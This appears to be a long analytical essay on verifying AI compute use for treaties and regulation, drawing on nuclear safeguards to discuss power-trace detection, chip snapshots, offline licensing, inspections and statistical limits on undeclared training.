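"Accounting for AI compute without a conservation law" takes its energy readings from a counter inside the chip, although the point of the method is to use a meter the operator doesn't control. Nvidia publishes no accuracy figure for that counter, and the 5% allowance comes from the power readings of much older chips. An external meter would have its own error and would also record losses in the power supply and the energy used for cooling. Both would widen the overhead range and raise β.

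Nobody has worked out the bound for a whole facility, which is difficult because the operator decides how to spread the declared work across the chips. Suppose one A100 is full of declared work and another is idle. If each has its own meter, the formula limits hidden work to zero on the full chip and 0.26 of a chip's capacity on the idle one. With one meter for both, the verifier can't tell which chip used the energy, so the uncertainty about the full chip's work could cover hidden work on the idle one. The limit on hidden work for the pair rises from 0.26 to 2.0 times the capacity of one chip.

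### What the shape of a power trace adds

The bound uses only the total energy, but a meter that takes frequent readings also shows how the power rises and falls. This pattern can indicate what kind of work ran, and Baker and colleagues' third method of compute accounting relies on it. The verifier credits the operator with the chip-hours when the power draw, or another physical signal, matched the pattern expected from the declared work. The verifier learns that pattern by running the work on similar chips or by modelling it.

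When many chips train a model together, their power draw follows a regular cycle. About once a second, they compute at high power and then exchange their results at lower power. Inference has no such cycle, because requests arrive irregularly and the system keeps changing the mix it is processing. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested on simulated data whether a meter for a whole facility could detect this cycle.

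The simulated data centre ran one dominant job, either training or inference, with four small training runs and four fine-tuning runs in the background. In the simulation of training, chips computed for 55 to 80% of each cycle, and their power draw fell by about 30% while they exchanged results. The detector had to classify the dominant job as training or inference from a five-minute power trace.

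A simple test for a beat at one fixed frequency works only if the beat is steady, and in practice it drifts. Every chip has to wait for the slowest, so one overheating chip slows the whole run. The detector therefore follows the beat as it moves:

1. It cuts the trace into overlapping 16-second pieces.
2. For each piece, it calculates how strong the fluctuations are at each frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second.
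3. It looks for the path through the pieces along which the fluctuations stand out most, with a penalty for each jump in frequency.
4. It reports training if the path's score exceeds a threshold.

When the operator concealed nothing and the threshold was set for 1% false alarms, the detector recognised at least 96% of the training traces, and all of them when the drift was moderate. The simple test recognised 98% with no drift but only 23% with moderate drift.

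The meter must take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, the detection rate fell to 33%. Averaging over a full second had almost the same effect, because the peaks and troughs of the beat cancelled out.

A false-alarm rate of 1% is high for continuous monitoring. A day has 288 five-minute windows, so an honest operator would trigger about three alarms daily. Kimpson and colleagues also tested a rule that combines evidence from successive windows, and it raised three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days of inference.

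The study's biggest weakness is its synthetic data. The training model comes from earlier work that drew on published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues built the inference model themselves and haven't checked it against real traces. The power draw of some real inference may also rise and fall regularly, for example when servers work through a large batch of stored prompts. A data centre might install batteries to smooth its power draw for the sake of the grid, and the verifier would then have to put its meter between the batteries and the chips.

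Studies of single chips use real measurements. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200 and took about 10 million readings a second. The published data include 930 five-second recordings of ordinary work, covering 17 open models and 25 non-AI workloads. A classifier trained on labelled recordings distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on model families that were not in its training data.

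A classifier of this kind needs examples of forbidden work. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) instead trained a detector only on declared work, using another H200, and the detector flagged anything different. The declared work was reading prompts, generating answers and sitting idle. The AI workloads all used one small model with 168 million parameters. In 23.4 hours of recordings, the detector flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training. As a continuous monitor, it raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

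That false-alarm rate would still be far too high for a large site. Probes on all 100,000 of the example site's accelerators would raise about 11,000 false alarms an hour. The true rate could be lower or much higher, since only about half an hour of the 8.8 hours was inference and the rest was idle time.

An alarm from Kimpson's detector means the chip did something undeclared, but not necessarily training. The detector raised alarms almost continuously while the chip ran undeclared non-AI test programs, such as plain matrix multiplications. The reference recordings therefore have to include every kind of declared work. When Kimpson left out prompt reading, the detector flagged all of it. References from a single day were also unreliable, causing the detector to flag 29% of the answer generation recorded on other days. The verifier has to supervise these recordings because, if they include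 training, the detector may treat training as normal.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026), by Rahman and Tajdari, describes a way to detect training without a probe, using nine counters that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use. Reading them once a second doesn't measurably slow the work, whereas a detailed software profiler can add 1,200 to 5,300% to the running time. Their classifier identified training with about 98% accuracy across nine types of chip, but a verifier would have to trust readings from hardware the operator controls.

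Operators can lower the detection rates of several of these methods by disguising their training, though this usually slows the training or reduces its learning efficiency.

Even a perfect detector of training wouldn't be enough to enforce a limit on the size of training runs. If an agreement allows fine-tuning and small training runs, a site can have a training beat for legitimate reasons. To tell whether a run is too large, the verifier has to estimate how many operations it took, which again depends on the total energy and all the uncertainty in β.

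## Records that could replace a physical residue

A power meter only shows what a site's chips were doing if the meter was running at the time, and the chips keep almost no trace of past work apart from a little wear. The alternative is to create a trace on purpose. Reactor graphite is useful to inspectors because it changes whenever the reactor runs and nobody can change it back. An artificial record would likewise have to form while the chips work, whether or not the operator declares the work, and the operator must be unable to alter or delete it afterwards.

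### Snapshots of the model

Shavit proposed recording the models themselves, in four steps:

1. At a random moment, the chip's firmware (the built-in software that controls it) freezes the chip and computes a hash of the model weights in its memory.
2. The chip keeps the hash. The operator stores a copy of the weights and a transcript of the training run, meaning the data, code and settings that produced them.
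3. Later, inspectors pick chips at random and read their hashes.
4. For each hash, the operator has to produce the matching weights and show that the transcript leads to them.

The last step relies on re-execution, so it is also vulnerable to forged transcripts. But it can also expose undeclared runs, because the chip determines when hashes are recorded and the operator has no acceptable transcript to account for the hashes from those runs.

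Inspectors would need to check about as many snapshots as they check chips when they sample a register. For a 95% chance of catching a run, that means eight snapshots if the run used 10²⁶ operations and about 930 if it used 10²⁴. Freezing each chip once a quarter on average would produce 100,000 snapshots, which is more than enough. The timing has to be unpredictable even to someone who knows when the last freeze happened. Otherwise the operator could start hidden work on a chip as soon as its quarterly freeze was over.

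A hash fails to match if a single bit differs, so the operator should keep exact copies of memory contents instead of recomputing them. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, and 100,000 copies of its full contents would fit on 4,000 two-terabyte drives. The drives would cost $360,000 at $90 each, less than 0.1% of the $432 million that the site's chip-hours are worth in a quarter.

Lost time is a bigger problem, because in a large training run one frozen chip holds up all the others. With 100,000 freezes in 90 days, one happens every 78 seconds on average. If copying the memory takes 20 seconds (at 4 gigabytes a second), a job that spans the whole site loses about a quarter of its time. Freezing all the chips together at 90 random moments would stop work for only half an hour in total over the 90 days. But an operator could then use the whole site for seven hours to do 10²⁴ hidden operations,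 with a 75% chance of avoiding every freeze.

Operators already save their models regularly in case hardware fails. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* finds that saving to storage can limit the size of training runs if storage doesn't grow with them, and that keeping copies in other chips' memory avoids this limit. An inspector can't rely on those copies, because they disappear when the chips are used for something else.

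The firmware also has to find the weights. Baker and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem, because an operator might disguise where its model and data are in memory.

Later designs move the recording out of the chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes "guarantee processors" that issue verifiable receipts showing what data the chips processed and what the chips did with it. A verifier could use the receipts to trace a finished model back to its training data. Scher and Thiergart describe a secure processor of this sort that saves snapshots of the chip's memory and sits inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if it detects tampering. They thought in 2024 that one version could be designed and tested in under two years and then added to existing chips.

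Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* proposes tapping the network cables between chips without altering the chips themselves. The taps send the verifier only signed hashes of the traffic, while the operator keeps the traffic itself. The verifier can later demand a random part of the traffic for analysis on a sealed-off computer that releases only an agreed result. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* also proposes hashing a cluster's traffic but doesn't attempt to find undeclared chips.

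### Counters that can't run backwards

A running total is a much simpler record than a snapshot. The verifier reads the counter at the start and end of the quarter and subtracts, as with a car's odometer. If the verifier misses a visit, the total can still be read at the next one, much as plutonium remains available to measure.

A trustworthy counter of operations would help most with honest but inefficient operators, such as the one at 11% utilisation whose declared work leaves most of its chip-hours unexplained. A reading close to the 8.6 × 10²⁵ operations that operator declared would clear it immediately. The operator would still have to explain any repeated operations. The chip would also need a separate total for each number format if the rules treat formats differently.

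Current chips don't have such a counter. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) write in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that even the H100 has no sealed log, and that anyone with full control of the host computer can reset, forge or suppress the chip's counters.

Energy is easier to count because the meter can sit outside the chip, in a sealed box on the power cable, and a company other than the chipmaker can build it. The seal protects the reading but can't lower the bound on hidden compute, which already assumes a perfect meter. Sealed servers are also harder to repair. If the example site replaces 450 chips a year, its staff would have to open a sealed server more than once a day on average, with someone watching.

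### Allowances that run out

A regulator can also limit a chip's use in advance. Under offline licensing, a chip works only while it has some allowance left, like a prepaid electricity meter. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, describes a version that manufacturers might be able to add to existing chips with a firmware update:

1. The regulator issues a licence, a small file with the chip's identity number, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles. It signs the file with a secret key.
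2. The chip checks the signature and the identity number. It also checks that the licence number is higher than any it has used before, and stores the new number so that nobody can use the licence twice.
3. The chip adds the allowance to a meter, which counts down as the chip runs.
4. At zero, the chip stops until it receives another licence.

Petrie's example licence covers 10¹⁵ clock cycles. An H100 running continuously at its top speed of 1.83 billion cycles a second would use it up in 6.3 days, so the chip would need about 14 licences a quarter.

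This allowance can be balanced exactly:

issued = spent + remaining

Plutonium balances because of physics. Licences balance because only the regulator may create them, and forging its signature is infeasible without the key. Petrie's version does need one more term, because a chip loses whatever is left on its meter when it powers off. If the example site had similar chips, its account for a quarter might look like this:

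| Entry | Licences |
|---|---|
| Issued | 1,500,000 |
| Spent | 1,300,000 |
| Not yet used | 150,000 |
| Left on the chips' meters | 40,000 |
| Lost at power-off | 10,000 |

An operator could abuse the last entry by spending some of its licences and reporting them as lost. The damage is limited, unlike with unmeasured plutonium waste, because the verifier can count the 10,000 lost licences as spent, and no report from the operator can raise the total above 1.5 million.

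Licences can be stored, unlike chip-hours, so the account has an opening and a closing stock that an inspector can check afterwards. Storage also lets an operator save up licences and keep its chips running after the regulator stops issuing new ones, a risk Petrie calls stockpiling. Petrie suggests that before the regulator grants more licences, it require signed evidence from the chips that they have used their old ones.

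Even a perfect licence account doesn't show what the cycles were used for. An H100 can do at most 540,672 16-bit operations per cycle, so each licence covers up to 5.4 × 10²⁰ operations. To rule out a run of 10²⁶ operations by rationing alone, the regulator would have to give the site fewer than 185,000 licences a quarter, about 13% of what the site needs to run continuously. Few operators would accept that. If the site gets more licences than that, the verifier still has to examine the work.

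Some designs use units closer to those in training limits. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) mentions licences for a number of operations or memory transfers, and would let the chip slow down instead of stopping when the licence runs out. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a budget in FLOP. Petrie prefers clock cycles because all AI chips can count them and they track how long the chip is in use. A chip probably also has several clocks, which it could compare to detect tampering.

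Petrie roughly estimates that the software would take three months for a proof of concept and six for a sturdier version. Memory is a tighter constraint, because the chip has to record used licences somewhere the owner can't rewrite. Petrie suggests spare eFuses, tiny fuses that a chip can blow but not restore, and thinks a chip may have only tens or hundreds of them. If each licence blows one fuse and a chip has 100 to spare, 6.3-day licences would use them up in less than two years of continuous running. With quarterly licences, the fuses would last 25 years, but a regulator that wanted to halt the chips might have to wait three months.

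States may object more strongly to the power that licensing gives the key holder, since a rival with the key could shut down their data centres by withholding licences. Petrie suggests requiring signatures from several regulators, mainly to protect against a stolen key. Baker and colleagues likewise want several parties to approve any use of a verification tool for enforcement.

### Proving that chips were idle

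Suppose the operator of the example site reports 30 million idle chip-hours in a quarter, equivalent to keeping about 13,900 chips switched off throughout. The operator wants the verifier to accept this figure as more than the remainder after subtracting the declared jobs from the site's total chip-hours.

The most convincing way to prove that chips are idle is to switch them off and seal the disconnected power supply, with a camera to detect a second cable. *Notes on software based compute usage verification* points out that visitors to a large data centre can check whether its GPUs are off. The operator would lose the use of the chips, and up to $60 million if it could have rented them all out. Even without customers for them, it would be less able to respond to a sudden rise in demand. Idle hours also tend to be scattered in gaps between jobs, so the operator would have to pack its work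 onto fewer machines before it could seal whole racks.

For shorter gaps, a machine could stay on and prove that its memory is full of useless data, which leaves no room for a model. The engineering firm Amodo Design has tested a way of doing this, described by samdorey, in *Memory Wipes*:

1. The verifier sends the machine a short random key.
2. The machine expands the key into enough data to fill its memory, using a long chain of hashes in which each value depends on earlier ones.
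3. The verifier asks for the values at random locations and allows about a millisecond for each answer.
4. A machine that had discarded a value would need at least 65,536 hashes to work it out again. The tested processor can do only about 40,900 in a millisecond, so it can't answer in time unless it stored the value.

If the operator has used 10% of the memory for something else, 29 questions have a 95% chance of exposing it. The verifier would have to keep asking at unpredictable times for as long as the machine was supposed to be idle.

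From tests on an H200 server, samdorey estimates that filling the memory of a GB200 compute tray with useless data would take 43 minutes, or 0.4% of an idle week. Filling its disks too could take more than 24 hours, or a seventh of the week, because the test drive, advertised at 4,000 megabytes a second, slowed to about 160. Leaving the disks out would be risky, since an operator could move the data there, use the memory, and put the data back later. A small part of the memory also has to hold the operating system, and the project hopes to keep this below a gigabyte.

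The verifier could instead keep the chips busy with tasks that are hard to solve but easy to check. Monfared and colleagues send such tasks to a GPU and measure how long the answers take. If the chip is also doing something else, its answers should arrive late. One task is similar to cryptocurrency mining, but the hashing it involves doesn't use the matrix units that perform most of the computation in training, so they also use large matrix multiplications. The verifier can check these with a few random combinations of rows and columns instead of repeating the whole calculation.

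Solving puzzles at the example site's full 100 MW for a week would use 16,800 megawatt-hours of electricity, which would cost about $1.3 million at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. The answers are also weaker evidence than a sealed power supply. Monfared and colleagues describe their measurements as heuristic indicators, not proofs. An operator that finds a faster way to solve the puzzles gains spare time, and an unregistered chip of the same type nearby could solve them for the declared chip.

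### Can anyone trust the record?

Critics can object that a record is only as trustworthy as the hardware and firmware that keep it. If a chip's log is false, inspectors have no physical residue of the computation to check it against.

The history of secure chips supports the objection. Monfared and colleagues list repeated successful attacks on the protected areas in Intel's and AMD's processors. They add that Nvidia says its secure mode is not meant to withstand advanced physical attacks. Shavit also accepts that someone with physical access may be able to defeat a chip's security, and the operator has physical access to every chip it owns.

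Petrie hopes that physical attacks will be too delicate to repeat on thousands of chips. That is reasonable for attacks that involve opening each chip, but a firmware flaw could affect every chip that runs the same version. Random sampling wouldn't help then, because the verifier could read snapshots from 930 different chips and all of them could be false for the same reason. Cankaya points out that a state can also practise on its own copies of the equipment until the attack works reliably.

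The usual reply is to avoid depending on any one device. Cankaya wants simple, non-programmable taps from different supply chains to hash the same traffic, so that the verifier can compare their results. An attacker would have to deceive all the taps at once and keep them producing plausible hashes, since the verifier would notice if the hashes stopped. A state cheating secretly also has to avoid detection every time. If it has a 10% chance of being caught each month, its chance of being caught within a year is 72%.

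The IAEA combines evidence in a similar way. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes how the agency compares a state's reports with the findings of agency inspectors and with outside information, such as news reports and tips from other states. For AI, Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification: security features in the chips, network taps, power and other physical sensors, whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence.

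Extra layers help only if they don't fail together. If three layers each miss a violation half the time and their failures are unrelated, all three miss it 12.5% of the time. But Baker and colleagues propose analysing data from both the taps and the sensors on computers that the two sides have jointly secured, so a compromised computer could undermine both layers. Whistleblowing doesn't depend on this equipment, but Baker and colleagues call its effectiveness unclear because it depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are.

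More monitoring also produces more discrepancies to investigate. A hash mismatch could result from cheating, a software bug or a bit flipped by a cosmic ray. Cankaya therefore wants the two sides to agree in advance on the steps for investigating a mismatch.

Progress on the hardware has been slow. Petrie suggested in April 2024 that existing chips might support offline licensing within a year. Nearly two years later, Monfared and colleagues wrote that high-end GPUs had no native features for limiting their use or holding owners to account after sale. Cankaya's design should in principle work with off-the-shelf parts, but it is a working draft, and Cankaya asks experts to find mistakes in it. Cankaya expects such a system would have to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. At the draft treaty's price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, the limit for 100,000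 chips would be about $310 million, and ideally $31 million.

### Seals and cameras

Cankaya also assumes that cameras, sensors or guards will have to watch the equipment for the foreseeable future, because nobody knows how to make it fully tamper-proof against a capable state. Containment and surveillance serve this purpose in nuclear safeguards. The IAEA's standard agreement treats material accountancy as the fundamental measure and containment and surveillance as a complement to it. For example, a seal on a plutonium container lets inspectors keep relying on an earlier measurement.

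Seals and cameras could support the chip count in the same way. If a seal on a rack breaks, inspectors can recount the chips and lose only time. But a broken seal on an idle rack removes the evidence that the rack was idle. Suppose inspectors find a broken seal on a row of 1,000 chips that they last checked 30 days ago. They have to add 720,000 chip-hours to the unexplained total, enough for about 10²⁴ operations at 40% utilisation. A seal that records when it was opened would narrow the unexplained period, as long as its clock is trustworthy.

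Verification would therefore have to rely much more on containment and surveillance for compute than for plutonium. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, reach a similar conclusion from a database of 33 arms control treaties. They recommend continuous monitoring as the primary layer for AI, with inspections as a backstop, although much of that monitoring would use outside sources such as power-grid and export data. They report that the IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, or two to three per facility. Such infrequent visits can work partly because the nuclear material is still there when inspectors return.

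An agreement on compute might instead need inspectors permanently on site. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would initially give inspectors ongoing physical access to the chips, and would ban concentrations of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. The treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles is a precedent. Andersson Sundén and colleagues write that thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. Watching the gate was useful because a missile is too big to leave any other way. Watching a data center's gate would also stop an operator from removing racks of chips, but a training run can start and finish without anything passing through the gate, so inspectors would have to monitor the power and network connections inside.

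Thirty inspectors at the example site would cost $2.4 to $3.9 million a year at the salaries that Andersson Sundén and colleagues give for international inspectors, or about 0.2% of the value of the site's chip-hours. Staffing would be harder on a larger scale, because a hundred such sites would need 3,000 inspectors, more than ten times as many as the IAEA had in 2021, and AI companies pay senior engineers several times what inspectors earn.

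Monitoring equipment would also need backups that nuclear inspectors can often do without. For material that is hard to measure again, such as spent fuel in storage casks, the IAEA can use two independent devices that shouldn't fail for the same reason. The case for duplication is stronger at a data centre, because all past computation is hard to measure again. If the example site has one monitor and it is out of action 1% of the time, 2.16 million chip-hours a quarter go unmonitored, enough for 3.1 × 10²⁴ operations. With two monitors that fail independently, the total falls to about 21,600 chip-hours. If both run on the same power supply, one power cut could disable them together, and the second monitor would add little.

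## A discrepancy figure for compute

A verifier that has counted the chips, read the meters and rerun some of the declared jobs still needs one number on which to base a decision. For compute, the nearest equivalent of material unaccounted for (MUF) is unaccounted compute:

U = T − V

T is the most operations the site could plausibly have done in the period. V is the declared work that the verifier has confirmed. Both must count the same kind of operation. If T counts hardware operations and V counts model operations, U will include operations the operator repeated.

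The answer depends heavily on how the verifier determines T. Suppose the operator of the example site has verified declarations for 2.8 × 10²⁶ operations and repeats none of them.

| Basis for the highest credible total | T | U |
|---|---|---|
| Peak capacity for the whole quarter | 7.8 × 10²⁶ | 5.0 × 10²⁶ |
| All chip-hours, at an assumed utilisation of 50% | 3.9 × 10²⁶ | 1.1 × 10²⁶ |
| Energy, at 0.9 trillion operations per joule | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 7 × 10²⁵ |

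The operator behaves the same way in every row, but only the energy estimate rules out a forbidden run of 10²⁶ operations.

### Errors in both terms

The peak-capacity figure needs no margin for error, because the chips can't exceed it. The other two totals are estimates that could be too low. If T₀ is the verifier's best estimate of the total, and it accepts a 5% chance of underestimating the gap, then

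U = (T₀ − V) + 1.645σ, where σ² = σ_T² + σ_V²

σ_T and σ_V are the standard deviations of the errors in the total and in the verified work. The formula assumes that the two errors are independent.

The error in the total has a random and a systematic part, as at a plutonium plant. For n chips, each with its own random error r and a shared systematic error s,

σ_T² = n × r² + n² × s²

At 40% utilisation, each chip at the example site does about 3.1 × 10²¹ operations a quarter. Suppose the verifier's estimate for a single chip has a random error of 20% and a systematic error of 5%.

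| Accelerators | Random error in the total | Systematic error in the total |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.0 × 10²² | 1.6 × 10²³ |
| 100,000 | 2.0 × 10²³ | 1.6 × 10²⁵ |
| 1,000,000 | 6.2 × 10²³ | 1.6 × 10²⁶ |

Random errors include meter noise and small differences between chips. Kimpson and colleagues leave meter noise out of their calculation because it averages away over a long enough period. Systematic errors include a wrong figure for the energy per operation or for the utilisation operators can achieve. The random error is four times larger than the systematic error for a single chip, but about 80 times smaller for 100,000 chips.

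The IAEA also separates short-term systematic errors from long-term ones, which last for the whole period under analysis. A meter calibration error lasts until someone recalibrates the meter, while a wrong energy figure for a chip model could last for years and affect every site that uses the chip. The verifier can reduce such an error by testing reference chips, but some unknown bias will remain.

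Verified work also has both kinds of error. If the verifier reruns 300 randomly chosen segments and all of them pass, it can be 95% confident that at most about 1% of the work is false. That limit is 2.8 × 10²⁴ operations, and the verifier can reduce it tenfold by rerunning 3,000 segments. But if the counting rule overcounts operations by 2%, V is too high by about 5.5 × 10²⁴, and rerunning more segments doesn't reduce that error.

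### How U differs from MUF

At an honest bulk plant, MUF scatters around zero, so an unusually large value suggests that material is missing. U, by contrast, is positive by construction even for an honest operator. If the operator declares every operation and the verifier confirms them all, U still averages 1.645σ because of the margin. Idle hours, slow software and repeated operations push it higher. U measures how much undeclared work could have taken place, so a positive value is no sign of guilt.

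A clearly negative U does need an explanation. Either the verifier's total is too low, perhaps because the operator runs its chips more efficiently than the verifier thought possible, or the operator has claimed work it didn't do.

The burden of proof also falls on different parties under the two figures. The IAEA starts from the hypothesis that nothing is missing, and treats a failure to reject it as a finding that no diversion occurred. With U, the verifier starts from the possibility of a violation and clears the operator only if U is smaller than the limit, L.

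This changes who suffers from poor measurements. At a plutonium plant with a fixed false-alarm rate, a larger σ means inspectors miss more thefts. With U, an operator that hides L operations has only a 5% chance of passing, whatever σ is, because the margin grows with σ. A larger σ instead makes honest operators more likely to fail. An honest operator with no idle hours or other unexplained capacity passes at least 95% of the time only if L is at least 3.29σ, the same expression as the smallest reliably detectable loss of plutonium.

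### Thresholds in law and in a draft treaty

The natural values for L are the compute thresholds that governments and researchers have already published. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The Act is in force, and the European Commission can amend the figure. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which applied from 2023 until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

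*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft by four researchers at MIRI, sets much lower limits. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and further training of existing models above 10²³, and requires approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². No government has adopted it, and the authors say the political will for such an agreement doesn't yet exist. They call their numbers best guesses.

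The table shows how quickly the example site could reach each threshold at 40% utilisation. The last column gives the largest standard error in the site's quarterly total that still satisfies the 3.29σ rule.

| Threshold | Consequence of exceeding it | Time needed at the example site | Largest standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ (US order, revoked) | Reports to the government | 29 days | 10% |
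| 10²⁵ (EU AI Act) | Extra duties for the developer | 2.9 days | 1% |
| 10²⁴ (draft treaty) | Ban on the run | 7 hours | 0.1% |
| 10²³ (draft treaty) | Ban on further training of an existing model | 42 minutes | 0.01% |
| 10²² (draft treaty) | Approval and monitoring | 4 minutes | 0.001% |

In a verification scheme, inspectors would use these thresholds as they use the significant quantity in nuclear safeguards, to judge how small a discrepancy matters. The significant quantity of plutonium, 8 kg, is an estimate of how much it takes to make a bomb, and that amount won't fall much in the next ten years. But nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, as the treaty's drafters concede. They also expect better algorithms and data to make models trained with 10²⁴ FLOP more capable in future. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, which they describe as near the frontier, took only about four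 to five times that much compute to train.

In *Proving the Negative*, an essay on arms control and AI, Daley (2026) defends training compute as a near-term warning indicator but not as a permanent measure of capability. A model can gain new abilities by doing more computation when it answers questions, without a new training run.

The legal thresholds also differ from a significant quantity in what they forbid. In Europe, a developer may exceed 10²⁵ FLOP if it meets the extra duties. U would therefore measure the room for an undeclared run above the threshold, though exceeding the threshold is not in itself illegal.

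### What a 5% error can detect

Suppose the verifier can estimate the example site's total of 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations with a standard error of 5%, and the error in the verified work is negligible. Then σ is 1.6 × 10²⁵, and 3.29σ is about 5 × 10²⁵.

That is good enough for a limit of 10²⁶ operations. An honest operator with no unexplained capacity has less than a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm. The operator could leave 4.9 × 10²⁵ operations unexplained, about 16% of the site's output, and still pass 95% of the time. That allowance has to cover unproven idle hours, repeated operations and customers' work that nobody can rerun.

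The same measurement is useless for a limit of 10²⁴. An operator that had hidden a run of that size would fail the test 95% of the time, and an honest one 94%. At the European threshold of 10²⁵, an honest operator would still fail 84% of the time.

To enforce the 10²⁴ limit, the verifier would need a standard error of about 0.1%. The IAEA expects 0.2% from uranium enrichment plants, the most precise type of bulk facility on its list. An error of 5% is closer to the 4% the agency expects from separate stores of nuclear scrap.

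Even the 10²⁶ limit is hard to check at a larger site. With a systematic error of 5%, 3.29σ reaches 10²⁶ when a site has about 195,000 accelerators of the type used at the example site. xAI reportedly has around 500,000 GPUs.

The 5% is an assumption, and a single power meter may do much worse. Kimpson and colleagues express their hidden-compute bound β as a share of capacity, which is 7.8 × 10²⁶ operations a quarter at the example site. As an illustration, a β of 0.059 would correspond to 4.6 × 10²⁵ operations there, and a β of 1.16 to 9 × 10²⁶.

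The smaller figure would satisfy a limit of 10²⁶ operations but not one of 10²⁵. The larger figure leaves room for nine forbidden runs. β would have to be below 0.13 to rule out 10²⁶ operations. These conversions treat the site as a single large A100, and no verifier can yet meet the conditions for 0.059.

### Choosing a period

An operator could split a run across two quarters and hide 6 × 10²⁵ operations in each. Each quarter's hidden work would be below 10²⁶, but the run's total of 1.2 × 10²⁶ would exceed it. The IAEA calls the similar gradual removal of nuclear material protracted diversion, as opposed to abrupt diversion, in which a significant quantity is taken at once.

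To catch a slow run, the verifier has to add up the accounts over the longest time a run could plausibly take. If the 5% error is the same in all four quarters, the annual σ is 6.2 × 10²⁵, and the smallest limit the verifier can reliably check is about 2 × 10²⁶. If each quarter's error is independent, that limit falls to 1.02 × 10²⁶. A verifier that can enforce a 10²⁶ limit over a quarter may therefore be unable to enforce it over a year.

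To combine the four quarters, the verifier should add up the best estimates and then apply one margin to the sum. With independent errors, that margin is 5.1 × 10²⁵. Each quarterly value of U already includes a margin of 2.6 × 10²⁵, so if the verifier added those values instead, the margins alone would come to just over 10²⁶ and every honest operator would probably fail.

Closing the account every week adds no error for compute, because a data centre has no equivalent of the plutonium inside running equipment, which must be estimated at each closing. One week's figure would not be conclusive, since the example site can do only 6 × 10²⁵ operations in seven days even at peak. The weekly figures would be added to a running total.

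The main benefit is speed. The site could finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in 29 days, two months before a quarterly account closed. Daley argues that finding a run after the operator has trained and copied the model provides information but no warning. Baker and colleagues estimate that the cost of checks rises roughly in proportion to their speed. They see little value in saving a few hours if the governments will need days to discuss the result.

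Frequent accounts also reveal more about the operator. Daley warns that even a series of highly aggregated reports could reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments. A rival that knew a site's chip count and saw its verified work every week could estimate its utilisation and perhaps guess when a large training run had begun.

### Many small gaps

An operator can also spread a run across sites. If ten sites like the example each hide 10²⁵ operations, together they complete a run of 10²⁶, but no site's account would reliably show a gap as small as 10²⁵.

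Adding up the ten accounts helps less if the sites share the same systematic error. If their errors are independent, the combined σ is 4.9 × 10²⁵ and the smallest limit the verifier can check is 1.6 × 10²⁶. If they share the same systematic error, the smallest limit is 5.1 × 10²⁶. A shared error is more realistic for sites with the same chips, because the verifier would probably use the same energy and efficiency figures for all of them. The verifier would need to reduce the shared error to 1% to enforce a limit of 10²⁶ across the ten sites.

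The parties therefore have to decide whose gaps to add together. Daley describes a run divided among firms or jurisdictions as a problem of accounting and attribution. For a domestic law that regulates developers, it makes sense to add up the gaps across each developer's sites and rented machines. For a treaty between rival states, the sum would have to cover all the sites a government could direct, even if they belong to competing companies, which makes both the total and its error larger.

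The draft treaty allows clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. At 40% utilisation, a cluster of that size would pass the monitoring threshold of 10²² operations in 18 days and would need about five years to do 10²⁴. About 61 such clusters working together could do 10²⁴ in a month. The draft addresses this by treating chips networked to share a workload as one cluster, wherever they are. The rule is sensible, but inspectors would have to discover the connection before they could apply it.

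The verifier could leave out sites whose connections are too slow for shared training, though it will be able to leave out fewer sites as long-distance training improves.

### Combining chip-hours and energy

The verifier can calculate one total from chip-hours at an assumed efficiency and another from energy. If both are sound upper limits, the verifier can use the smaller one, which in the first table is the energy total. At 1.35 trillion operations per joule instead of 0.9 trillion, the energy total would be 5.2 × 10²⁶ operations and the chip-hour total would be smaller.

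Choosing the smaller of two uncertain limits raises the risk that the chosen limit is too low. If each has a 5% chance of being too low and their errors are independent, there is nearly a 10% chance that at least one is too low. To keep the overall risk at 5%, the verifier has to reduce the chance of error for each limit to about 2.5% by increasing the margin from 1.645σ to 1.96σ.

For training, Baker and colleagues warn that the most cautious versions of the two methods contradict each other. The first assumes the greatest possible efficiency, which in training often means repeating some calculations, while the second assumes no repeats. An operator can't meet both assumptions at once, but if the verifier uses the smaller total, the operator needs a good result from only one method.

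The verifier could also average two best estimates. If their errors are independent and each is 5%, the average has an error of 3.5%, and the smallest limit the verifier can check at the example site falls from 5.1 × 10²⁵ to 3.6 × 10²⁵. The improvement is smaller if both estimates depend on the same guess about what kind of work the chips were doing.

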